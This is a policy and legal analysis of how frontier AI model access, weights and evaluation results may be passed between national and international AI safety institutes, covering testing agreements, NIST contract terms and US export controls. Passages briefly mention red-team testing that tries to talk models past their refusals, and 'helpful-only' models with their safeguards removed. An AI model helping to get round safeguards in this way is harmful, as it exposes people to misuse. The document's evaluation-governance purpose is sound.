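# Limits on Sharing Frontier AI Model Access and Test Results with Foreign and International Evaluators

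## What can be passed on, and to whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model evaluation is a set of tests of what such a model can do, especially what harm it could help someone do. Testers may ask the model to plan a cyberattack, try to talk it out of its refusals, or give it tools and watch how it handles a long task. The developer, the company that trains the model and controls access to it, runs many of these tests itself. Outside testers run others, preferably before release, because later findings cannot change the decision to release the model.

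Outside testers depend on what the developer gives them, which is often not much. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the British government's institute and the firm Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

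A few government institutes have standing arrangements with developers. An international evaluator, a testing body that answers to several states, might have none, and would then have to get access or information from one of those institutes. This is called onward sharing, which happens when the party that first received model access, weights or test results passes them to another party.

### The institutes

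The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and in 2026 it took a third name, shown on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Five developers have agreements with it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. Evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part, so some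 onward sharing within that government is already routine.

Even so, CAISI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that it had no permanent leader in November.

That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the British science and technology department established in November 2023. Much of its work depends on pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before customers can use it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand this access and relies on developers' goodwill. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not want to mandate requirements for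 developers.

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act through the EU AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) traces these powers to Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Despite these powers, the EU waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

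All three belong to a network that governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network completed its first guidance document in 2026, on matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. The members promised less about sharing the results themselves. According to the founding mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), they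 planned to share the most relevant research findings "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to whichever institute holds the findings.

In practice, the American and British institutes hold most of these agreements. Both are in countries with frontier developers, and Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that this gives them unusually strong control over what the rest of the network can learn. An international evaluator without its own agreements would be in the same position as the other members, or a worse one if it were outside the network.

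### The things that might be shared

Types of "access" differ greatly in what they let a recipient do. The most consequential is a copy of the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer. An evaluator with a copy can inspect the model's internal workings, retrain it to test for capabilities masked by its refusals, and keep testing for as long as it likes. It can also keep its test questions private, whereas a developer can see any questions sent to its servers and could train its next model on them. But nobody can recall a copy. If the weights leak, a rival state can use them to catch up with the developer, and criminals can misuse them, the two dangers that Thurnherr stresses. A thief can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and no one will be logging the queries.

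Remote access means using a model over a network while its weights stay on the developer's or a host's machines. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator gets the version that customers have or will have. That is enough to test the safeguards as sold, but not to find out what the model can do without them. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of queries may keep a tester from reaching statistically significant results. A stolen login to a model already on sale gives the thief roughly what a subscription would. Before release, a stolen login gives a competitor an early look at the product, which has some value, though the developer can close the account.

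A login to a version with reduced safeguards is more useful and more dangerous. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or may switch off the classifiers, separate filters that screen prompts and answers. The tester can then tell whether a model is unable to help with a weapon or merely refuses to. Developers frequently give CAISI models of this kind, according to NIST. However, a malicious person could use the same login to get capable help with causing harm. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses one to mount a cyberattack.

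Remote access can also allow more than asking the model questions. With what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access, the tester may retrain the model on chosen data through the developer's interface, or see the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access also opens up the model's internal states. Each step makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also reveals more about the model. A tester can infer the model's size and architecture from those probabilities, and from richer signals may recover some of its parameters or, at the extreme, weights. Remote access can therefore give away some of what a copy would. Charnock and colleagues still think leaks by evaluators are unlikely, and that most of the risk could be contained by interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers, together with audit trails and accounts that expire.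 Their argument rests largely on what works in other industries, where what needs protecting is seldom as easy to copy as a file of weights.

Developers can also share internal documents covering the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's own test results and the design of its safeguards. These documents let an evaluator target its tests and check the company's claims. UK AISI reports in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it received this sort of material from Anthropic and OpenAI, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. If such documents leak, competitors can copy the method for building a dataset, and attackers can learn the threshold at which a filter is triggered. Sometimes a developer can provide a short statement instead of a document. OpenAI once gave the evaluation group METR an attestation that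 METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, without showing METR those results in full.

Raw test transcripts record what the testers typed and what the model answered. A second evaluator can use them to check the first one's work, for example to see whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort by the testers. The transcripts are also where hazardous content collects, including details about particular pathogens, the exact wording that got past a safeguard, and the scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) that made an attack succeed.

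A full report gives the methods, settings, results and margins of error, but leaves out most of what transcripts contain. Recipients need the margins to compare models. Canada's institute gives an example in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The recipient of a full report can judge this and perhaps repeat the test. A leaked report does less damage than leaked transcripts, but Thurnherr warns that a hostile group can learn from the results about a line of research it had not considered, and that the methods testers use to draw out a dangerous ability work just as well for someone who wants to use it.

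A public summary is safe to share because the evaluator has already removed whatever could help an attacker, but readers have to take its conclusion on trust. Publication is not guaranteed either. ABC News reported that by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports.

### The possible recipients

Whether material can be passed on depends on what it is, who would receive it, and when. Thurnherr sorts what the two leading institutes hold into three groups. The institutes should share the first group, evaluation standards and testing software, with the whole network by default. The second group is the results of pre-release tests once the model has been released, and the institutes should decide case by case whether to share them. Before release, those results belong in the third and most restricted group, along with model weights and pre-release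 access. The institutes should withhold this group from the network for now, though they might share some of it with particular allies. The same report can therefore move from the third group to the second when the model is released. This sorting is one researcher's provisional judgement, and Thurnherr expects it to need frequent revision.

An allied institute is the easiest recipient. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) records that CAISI and UK AISI worked together on the two companies' systems in 2025. But both companies were cooperating with both institutes, so the case provides little evidence about whether either institute could have brought in a third party that the companies had not invited.

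A testing institute's finding that a safeguard fails is advice to the developer, but the same finding may start an enforcement case if it is passed to a regulator such as the EU AI Office. Developers that volunteer information to an institute therefore have reason to object to such sharing, and Thurnherr's main worry about oversharing is that companies would respond by telling their own institute less. CAISI also has reason to object, because its duties, as NIST lists them, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is awkward within the network, because the EU is a member and its AI Office takes part.

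US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". This can include releases to foreign nationals on the institute's own staff, who are easy to overlook as recipients.

An international body with staff from many states combines these difficulties. A rule based on nationality may have to be satisfied for each employee. Some member states may be rivals of the developer's home country, and more recipients mean more chances of a leak. Opinions differ on how far to trust even the existing network. Canada's institute lists the network's members among those who could securely receive accounts of how testers broke a model's safeguards. A year earlier, Thurnherr listed detailed evaluation methods among the things to consider case by case. The Frontier Model Forum,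 the developers' own association, is cautious by default about biological tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* supports wider circulation only where there is high confidence that it will do no harm.

### Three requests to one institute

Suppose an international evaluator, with staff from many countries and no agreements with developers, learns that a national institute is testing an unreleased model. The evaluator asks the institute for a login to the model, a copy to run on its own machines, and the full test report.

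The developer decides who gets a login, and its contract with the institute may forbid the institute from sharing its own. Export law may also affect remote use from abroad. A government may also ask for a delay. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It dropped the request the next month, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. An evaluator that depends on an institute for access can lose it in the same way.

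An institute may be unable to pass on a copy of the weights because it has only remote access. If it holds the weights, the contract applies again, and export law applies most directly here because a file of weights would be going abroad. An informal request could also stop the transfer.

The report is the only one of the three items that the institute wrote itself, but the institute still may not be free to share it. The report may contain a lot of the developer's proprietary information, meaning the business and technical details that an agreement protects, and some of the technical content may fall under export rules. A government that wants its own agencies to see the results first can ask the institute to wait. Classification is another barrier to all three requests. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and even a developer that is happy to share the report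 abroad cannot declassify it.

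## Confidentiality and consent terms in testing agreements

A testing agreement is the contract or memorandum under which a developer gives an institute access. Its confidentiality terms determine what the institute may do with logins, files and findings, and they apply even where export law allows sharing. NIST has announced CAISI's agreements with the five developers in press releases but does not appear to have published their text. Outsiders have to infer the terms from those announcements, from contracts NIST uses for other work, and from statutes that bind federal employees regardless of the contract.

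### CAISI's agreements since 2024

The oldest agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for giving the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring capabilities and reducing risks. From the start, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart. It is unknown how the memoranda provided for this collaboration. The companies may have consented to sharing between the two institutes, or each institute may have had its own access and discussed only what both had already seen.

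CAISI later renegotiated both memoranda. NIST disclosed this on 5 May 2026, when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It explained that the older partnerships had to reflect CAISI's directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not list the terms that changed.

CAISI often tests models with weakened safeguards, so the terms of its testing agreements have to protect models that are dangerous as well as valuable. The terms also have to allow for evaluators from other agencies, who regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes.

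The May 2026 announcement lists only American recipients and mentions no foreign partner, while the 2024 announcement included the British institute. This might mean that the renegotiated terms are narrower. The evidence is weak, since press releases can omit details and the two institutes were still working together in 2025. A stronger hint is that one stated purpose of the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". An agency that gathers results partly to see how its country compares with rivals has a reason not to share some of them abroad.

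Within a week the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website. Courtney Rozen reported for Reuters on 11 May that the link led to an error page and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions about the deletion, and Microsoft, Google and xAI made no public statement, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The agreements presumably still stand, since deleting a press release does not end a contract, but the release was the fullest public description of them.

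### NIST's standard agreement with a company

NIST usually contracts with companies for research through a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Its template for agreements with a single company, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), is probably the closest public text to CAISI's frontier agreements. The template is older than frontier model testing, and those agreements may differ from it on any point.

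NIST also signs CRADAs with members of its AI Consortium, which it announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and renamed in May 2026. These CRADAs are a poorer guide to the terms of testing agreements, although the consortium's subject is closer. NIST now gives the template only to applicants who qualify. More importantly, members work together on measurement methods, and NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. Organisations outside the United States may apply, subject to screening. An international evaluator that joined would have a say in testing methods but would not get access to a frontier model. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* notes that any rules for classified or national-security work in the consortium were still to come when it relaunched.

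Clause 5.1 of the one-company template sets the confidentiality rule. The company gives NIST only the proprietary information needed for the research plan, and marks it as proprietary. NIST may use the information only for the purposes in that plan, and may not disclose it in any form to any other person or entity without the company's written consent, unless the law requires disclosure. If someone asks NIST for the information, NIST must promptly tell the company.

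The clause has no exception for allied governments, international bodies or other US agencies. The frontier agreements must treat other US agencies differently, because their evaluators take part in CAISI's tests. Either the text allows sharing within the federal government or the developers have consented to it separately. In both cases, the developer had to agree to who could receive the information.

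Under the template, proprietary information is confidential scientific, business or financial information that the company developed entirely at private expense. Model weights, the design of a safety filter and the company's internal test results would easily qualify. However, information loses this status if it becomes public through no fault of NIST, if the company gives it to someone else without a duty of confidentiality, or if NIST works it out independently. NIST may therefore share with anyone what the company reveals at a product launch, such as a published description of its safeguards. If customers can use a model only over a network, its weights stay proprietary after release because the company has never made them public.

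Under clause 11.6, NIST cannot transfer its rights under the agreement without the company's prior written consent, so it could not give its place as a tester to a foreign institute without that consent. Clause 4.1 requires NIST to return or destroy any material the company provided when the agreement ends, unless both sides agree otherwise in writing. The template does not specify whether a file of weights is "material" or "information", but NIST could not keep it indefinitely or pass it on either way.

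The template has looser rules for test results. It calls all recorded information first produced in the project "CRADA Data", and each side may use this data for its own purposes, subject to its other obligations. Before either side publishes, the other has 30 days to review the draft for proprietary information and unprotected inventions, but it cannot veto publication. A developer could object that a report reveals how its filter works, but the clause gives it no grounds to object to a bad score.

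The 30-day review applies to public disclosure. Read literally, it would not require CAISI to show the developer a report before sending it in confidence to another institute, though the consent rule would still protect any proprietary information in the report. A developer would probably contest this reading, and a careful drafter would extend the review to cover confidential sharing.

NIST has used a stricter rule elsewhere. Its sample agreement for a food-testing consortium it set up in 2026 restricts some data that NIST's own staff produce. The restriction covers data that came from using something a company contributed and that would be a trade secret or confidential commercial information if it had come from a company. For five years, NIST may not disclose such data to any third party without the contributing company's written permission. A similar clause in CAISI's agreements would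 give developers control over much of CAISI's own findings. Five years is also far longer than any model has stayed at the frontier.

Either side can end the one-company agreement on 30 days' notice, and NIST can end it immediately if a foreign company or government gains control of its partner. The foreign-control clause does not affect who receives the results. The 30-day right to leave probably matters more for onward sharing, because a developer that dislikes what CAISI has done with its information can stop supplying models a month later without having to win a lawsuit.

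### A contract for testing chatbots

NIST has published one agreement that deals directly with testing language models over a network, the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*. It covers NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which examines chatbots that companies submit voluntarily. The model stays on the company's servers, and NIST receives access credentials and some connecting software. NIST may not redistribute either except as the agreement authorises. It must delete both within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one copy to show that it followed the rules.

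A company that submits a model agrees that the model's answers are not proprietary. NIST may publish anonymised transcripts, scores and its own analysis at its discretion, and may share them with other companies that have submitted models. If the company withdraws, NIST can keep using the answers it has already collected.

ARIA's test scenarios help to explain why a company would accept these terms. They have names such as "TV Spoilers" and "Meal Planner", and a leaked transcript from one of them would do little harm. Developers are unlikely to offer CAISI the same terms, because its transcripts could show a model with its safeguards removed explaining how to attack a power grid. Still, the ARIA agreement is evidence that one contract can restrict access to a model while allowing the test results to be shared.

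It also shows how to bring in outsiders. NIST planned from the start to have contractors run the test interface and manage the users, so the agreement provides for contractors and keeps NIST responsible for its own obligations when contractors do the work. A developer and CAISI could likewise name an international evaluator before testing begins. Under the 2018 template, they could name the evaluator in the research plan or add it later through an amendment that both sides sign.

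### The statutes behind the terms

Even a generous contract would be subject to federal law. Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which authorises CRADAs, forbids the disclosure of trade secrets, and of privileged or confidential commercial or financial information, that a laboratory obtains from a company taking part in a CRADA. The definition of this information comes from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request federal records. Under that Act such information is exempt, so an agency may refuse requests for it. Section 3710a goes further and bars disclosure whether or not anyone has asked.

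The section has no explicit exception for information that the company agrees to release. NIST's template still treats written consent as sufficient, presumably because a company that permits a disclosure gives up its claim to confidentiality to that extent.

Congress gave laboratories more discretion over their own results. If a laboratory produces information that would have been a trade secret or confidential had it come from the company, its director "may" protect it for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests. A 2021 amendment allows up to 30 years where the agency finds that a technology, such as nuclear technology, could need that long to reach the market. CAISI must therefore keep a developer's secrets, but the statute lets it choose whether to protect its own findings. The food-testing agreement makes that optional protection a commitment to the company.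 If CAISI has made developers the same commitment, the obstacle to sharing its findings is the contract, which the parties could change without Congress.

Section 3710a may not govern the frontier agreements. According to Axios, a government spokesperson was still calling the Anthropic and OpenAI documents "MOUs" in May 2026, and a memorandum of understanding is not necessarily a CRADA. Still, the statute defines a CRADA by its content rather than its name. Under a CRADA, the government provides staff, facilities or other resources but no money, the company provides resources of its own, and both put them towards specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. A deal in which a developer supplies a model and CAISI supplies the testers could meet that description. But NIST does not always rely on section 3710a. The ARIA agreement cites other sections of Title 15, and CAISI's lawyers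 could have done the same.

The Trade Secrets Act applies in either case. This section of the U.S. Code, titled *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, makes it a crime for individual officials to disclose confidential information without authorisation. It covers information that federal employees obtain through their work, or through an examination their agency carries out, if it relates to a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work", among other things. An employee who discloses it "to any extent not authorized by law" faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job.

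The Act treats disclosure to an allied government the same as disclosure to a newspaper. A CAISI employee who is unsure whether a paragraph in a report describes a developer's processes therefore has good reason to leave it out or wait for written permission. But the Act punishes only disclosure that the law does not authorise. Congress could authorise sharing with named foreign institutes. An agreement that expressly allows sharing, made under a statute that authorises NIST to make such agreements, would at least give the employee a good defence.

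The Act also helps explain why developers may be more willing to share secrets with CAISI than with an international body. Its penalties apply mainly to US government officers and employees. A British civil servant or an international evaluator's technician is outside that group, so once the information goes abroad, its protection depends on the recipient's own law and any contract the recipient has signed. A body with staff from many countries would have to show developers what would replace the American penalties.

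### The British memoranda

The UK has published more than the US about its dealings with developers, although the documents contain limited information. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about public services, science and the economy. Its only provision on testing is that Anthropic and the British government will continue their research collaboration on capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed five months later. It provides that the two sides "may" develop a new programme for sharing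 technical information and spread knowledge of model capabilities and risks "across government", which in context means the British government.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, contains the firmest commitment to access. Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, along with more technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The memorandum runs for 36 months. It does not define "priority", so it is unclear whether UK AISI comes ahead of other governments or only ahead of ordinary customers.

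None of the three memoranda has a clause protecting commercial secrets. The Google DeepMind memorandum has a paragraph on shared data, but it concerns privacy law and requires a separate agreement before the parties process personal data. It would protect the people in a dataset, not the design of a model. Google DeepMind also expresses support for the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, an arrangement for cooperation in science and technology. The other two memoranda mention no foreign government. None of the three has a term that permits or forbids UK AISI to pass on access or results.

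UK AISI is probably not free to share test results. Each memorandum is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts. Developers that hand over unreleased models and details of their safeguards probably insist on such contracts, which would contain the confidentiality terms. Even without them, UK AISI could lose access to a developer's next model if it forwarded a report against the developer's wishes, though doing so might not break any published promise.

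### Whose consent each request needs

Suppose the international evaluator from the earlier example asks CAISI for the login, the copy of the model and the test report. Suppose also that CAISI's agreements resemble NIST's public ones and that contract terms are the only obstacle.

CAISI needs the developer's consent to share its login with an international evaluator. It may not redistribute its credentials under terms like ARIA's, or transfer its rights under terms like those of the 2018 template. The evaluator would do better to ask the developer directly, because these confidentiality rules restrict what NIST does with the company's property but leave the company in control of it. Under the ARIA agreement, for example, the company expressly keeps the right to give the same credentials to others. As far as the contract goes, a developer could therefore open an account for the evaluator without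 asking CAISI.

CAISI would also need the developer's consent to send a copy of the weights to another body, and a short letter of approval might not be enough. Any weights CAISI holds are for the purposes in a research plan, and it must return or destroy them at the end. The other body's own tests would be a new purpose, so CAISI and the developer would probably have to amend the plan as well.

The report is a harder case because its parts may need different permissions. CAISI needs the developer's written consent to share passages that contain the developer's proprietary information, or it can cut them. Under the one-company template, CAISI would be free to share its own scores and conclusions. Under a clause like the one in the food-testing agreement, for five years it would need the developer's permission to share any findings that count as confidential. The evaluator could also ask the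 developer for the report. Under the one-company template, NIST and the company exchange all project data, and the company may use the data for its own purposes. The ARIA agreement is less helpful, since it lets the company release its model's answers but not the rest of the transcripts.

If the evaluator asks UK AISI instead, the published memoranda do not require anyone's consent to share any of the three items. In practice, UK AISI would almost certainly ask the developer first, because there may be unpublished contracts that require it and because UK AISI could otherwise lose access. It would also have to ask CAISI before sharing anything it had received from CAISI in confidence.

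Even if a developer consents to the release of its test results, the institute's own government may object. On 26 June 2026, a few weeks after an executive order on AI and security, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, the order came from within the government, and a developer's consent could not have lifted it.

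## When sharing a model counts as an export

An institute's transfer of a model or a report abroad may need a licence from the US government even if the developer has agreed to it in writing. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of American goods, software and technical information that have civilian uses and, often, military ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is part of the Commerce Department, like CAISI, administers them. BIS wrote most of the rules for things that travel, such as machine tools and blueprints. A hosted model stays on a server, but users anywhere can send it questions, and lawyers disagree about whether the developer exports anything when a foreigner uses it.

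### The terms in the regulations

The EAR apply to items, meaning physical products, software and technology. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere are "subject to the EAR". So are some foreign-made items, such as those with enough controlled US content. If model weights count as software or technology, a frontier model in Virginia and a copy of it in London are both subject to the EAR.

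An institute can lawfully export many items that are subject to the EAR without a licence. Whether it needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an export control classification number (ECCN). Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence.

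"Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, defines it as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or other technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm note that quotes this definition, adds that the EAR's own definition contains the word "models". The word has been there since at least 1996, so it was not written with AI models in mind. Information that does not meet the definition is outside the EAR, which matters a great deal for test results.

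An export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Sending a file abroad over the internet counts, and so does carrying a drive on a flight out of the country. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when a British institute gives its copy of an American item to a British university.

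Sharing technology can also count as an export when nothing crosses a border. A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges either with a foreign person in speech or writing. US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are not foreign persons. A release inside the United States is a deemed export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release in London to an Indian national is a deemed reexport to India, unless an exemption applies. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run.

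Published information is outside the EAR. Unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. A developer that lets anyone download its weights removes them from the regulations, with narrow exceptions for encryption software and some firearms files. Selling subscriptions to a hosted model probably does not remove its weights from the regulations, because subscribers get only the model's answers.

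### The short life of the control on weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also contained the first export control on model weights, under a new technology classification, ECCN 4E091. According to the AI newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026), the entry covered closed-weight models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

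The control did not cover published weights or closed models less capable than the best open model. A licence exception covered many transfers to organisations based in 18 partner countries, including the UK, so an institute such as UK AISI might have been able to receive weights without an individual licence. The control also had exceptions for developers' employees, which The Memo mentions.

The control was otherwise broad. It applied worldwide to weights made abroad in facilities that used certain American chips, even if someone had since retrained or compressed them. A British company that trained a model in Britain on such chips could have needed American permission to share it.

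The rule also affected cloud companies by presuming that some computing services for Chinese customers would lead to an unauthorised export of the resulting model, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) says that cloud companies were to ask whether a customer intended to export the model and to apply for a licence if one was required. The concern was that the customer would take the finished weights home. Even this rule did not treat querying someone else's model as an export.

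BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The announcement did not change the regulations, and the official text still contained the provision on foreign-made weights in April 2026. BIS rescinded the rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The change removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

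The control list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights probably fall into EAR99, in which case a developer could usually send them to an allied institute without a licence. But BIS can still tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The Commerce Department did so in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the first use of these powers to control access to a model.

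### Why remote access seemed to be exempt

For 17 years, companies relied on three letters in which BIS answered questions about cloud computing. They are called advisory opinions.

In the first, BIS (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power over the internet. It concluded that this service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. But sending customers software that was subject to the EAR would be an export. Unpublished manuals, instructions and technical help could also count as technology. BIS added that Americans need a licence for services they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even if they export nothing.

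In the 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign IT administrators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013).

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the case of a hosted model. A company asked about an online store whose customers used software on the company's servers without downloading it. The opinion concluded that no software is exported, because the user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back. It reached the same conclusion for foreign government users, even for encryption software that the company would have needed a licence to send them. A government tester typing prompts into a model on an American server is in much the same position. BIS (2026) has since issued a rule on remote use of chips, but it has not published a general reversal of the 2014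 reasoning.

However, each opinion answered one company's question about stated facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. None considered software that can write a working cyberattack or explain a laboratory method. The 2014 letter also said that "there may be export of technology" even where no software was exported. This would matter if a model's answer contained controlled technical information, because the answer is sent to the user.

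Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the status of prompts and replies as unsettled. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights stay in the United States, while users abroad get access to a capability without possessing the technology. The argument for regulating this access is that a foreign attacker may need only the capability. But the regulations define an export by what someone ships, transmits or releases, and a useful service may involve none of these. On the text of the regulations alone, this objection seems stronger than the argument for regulation when it comes to ordinary prompting. It is weaker where the answers themselves contain controlled technology, and no court ruling has settled the matter.

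The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 statute to give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a company blog post on chip controls. The bill was still pending at the end of June 2026, when Mayer Brown cited it as evidence that BIS did not yet have this authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it passed, BIS would presumably still have to decide which remote uses need a licence.

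### The November 2026 rule on chips

The interim rule that removed the control on weights also dealt with remote access to chips. Chinese companies had been using American chips they could not import by renting computing power in third countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving the chips also needs a licence.

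"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure of chip capacity. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

None of this requires a licence for a British or Kenyan evaluator to log in to a frontier model. The rule controls chips, and whether it applies depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets. A Chinese evaluator comes closer to being covered, because the rule includes indirect as well as direct access to computing power, but an ordinary set of tests is unlikely to need hundreds of chips at once.

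The rule is also some evidence of what BIS considers an export. If BIS believed remote use was already an export, it could have required licences for remote users directly, but it attached the new requirement to shipments and transfers of chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for remote access without overturning it. But the rule is not a promise to leave model access alone. BIS attributes it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which were concerned about evasion of chip controls. Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule contains contestable claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements. BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

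### Applying the definitions to evaluators

**Copying weights to a foreign institute.** A developer in California that sends unpublished weights to an institute in London has almost certainly exported them. The regulations cover any transmission out of the country, and BIS treated weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091. Since November, the developer probably doesn't need a licence to send them to London, unless BIS has told it otherwise. An institute in an embargoed country, or one with military ties in China, would face other restrictions.

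Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, as long as nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of a model in London, but the institute could not run the model without the key. If the weights required a licence and the developer had none, it would need comparable permission to knowingly give the institute the key.

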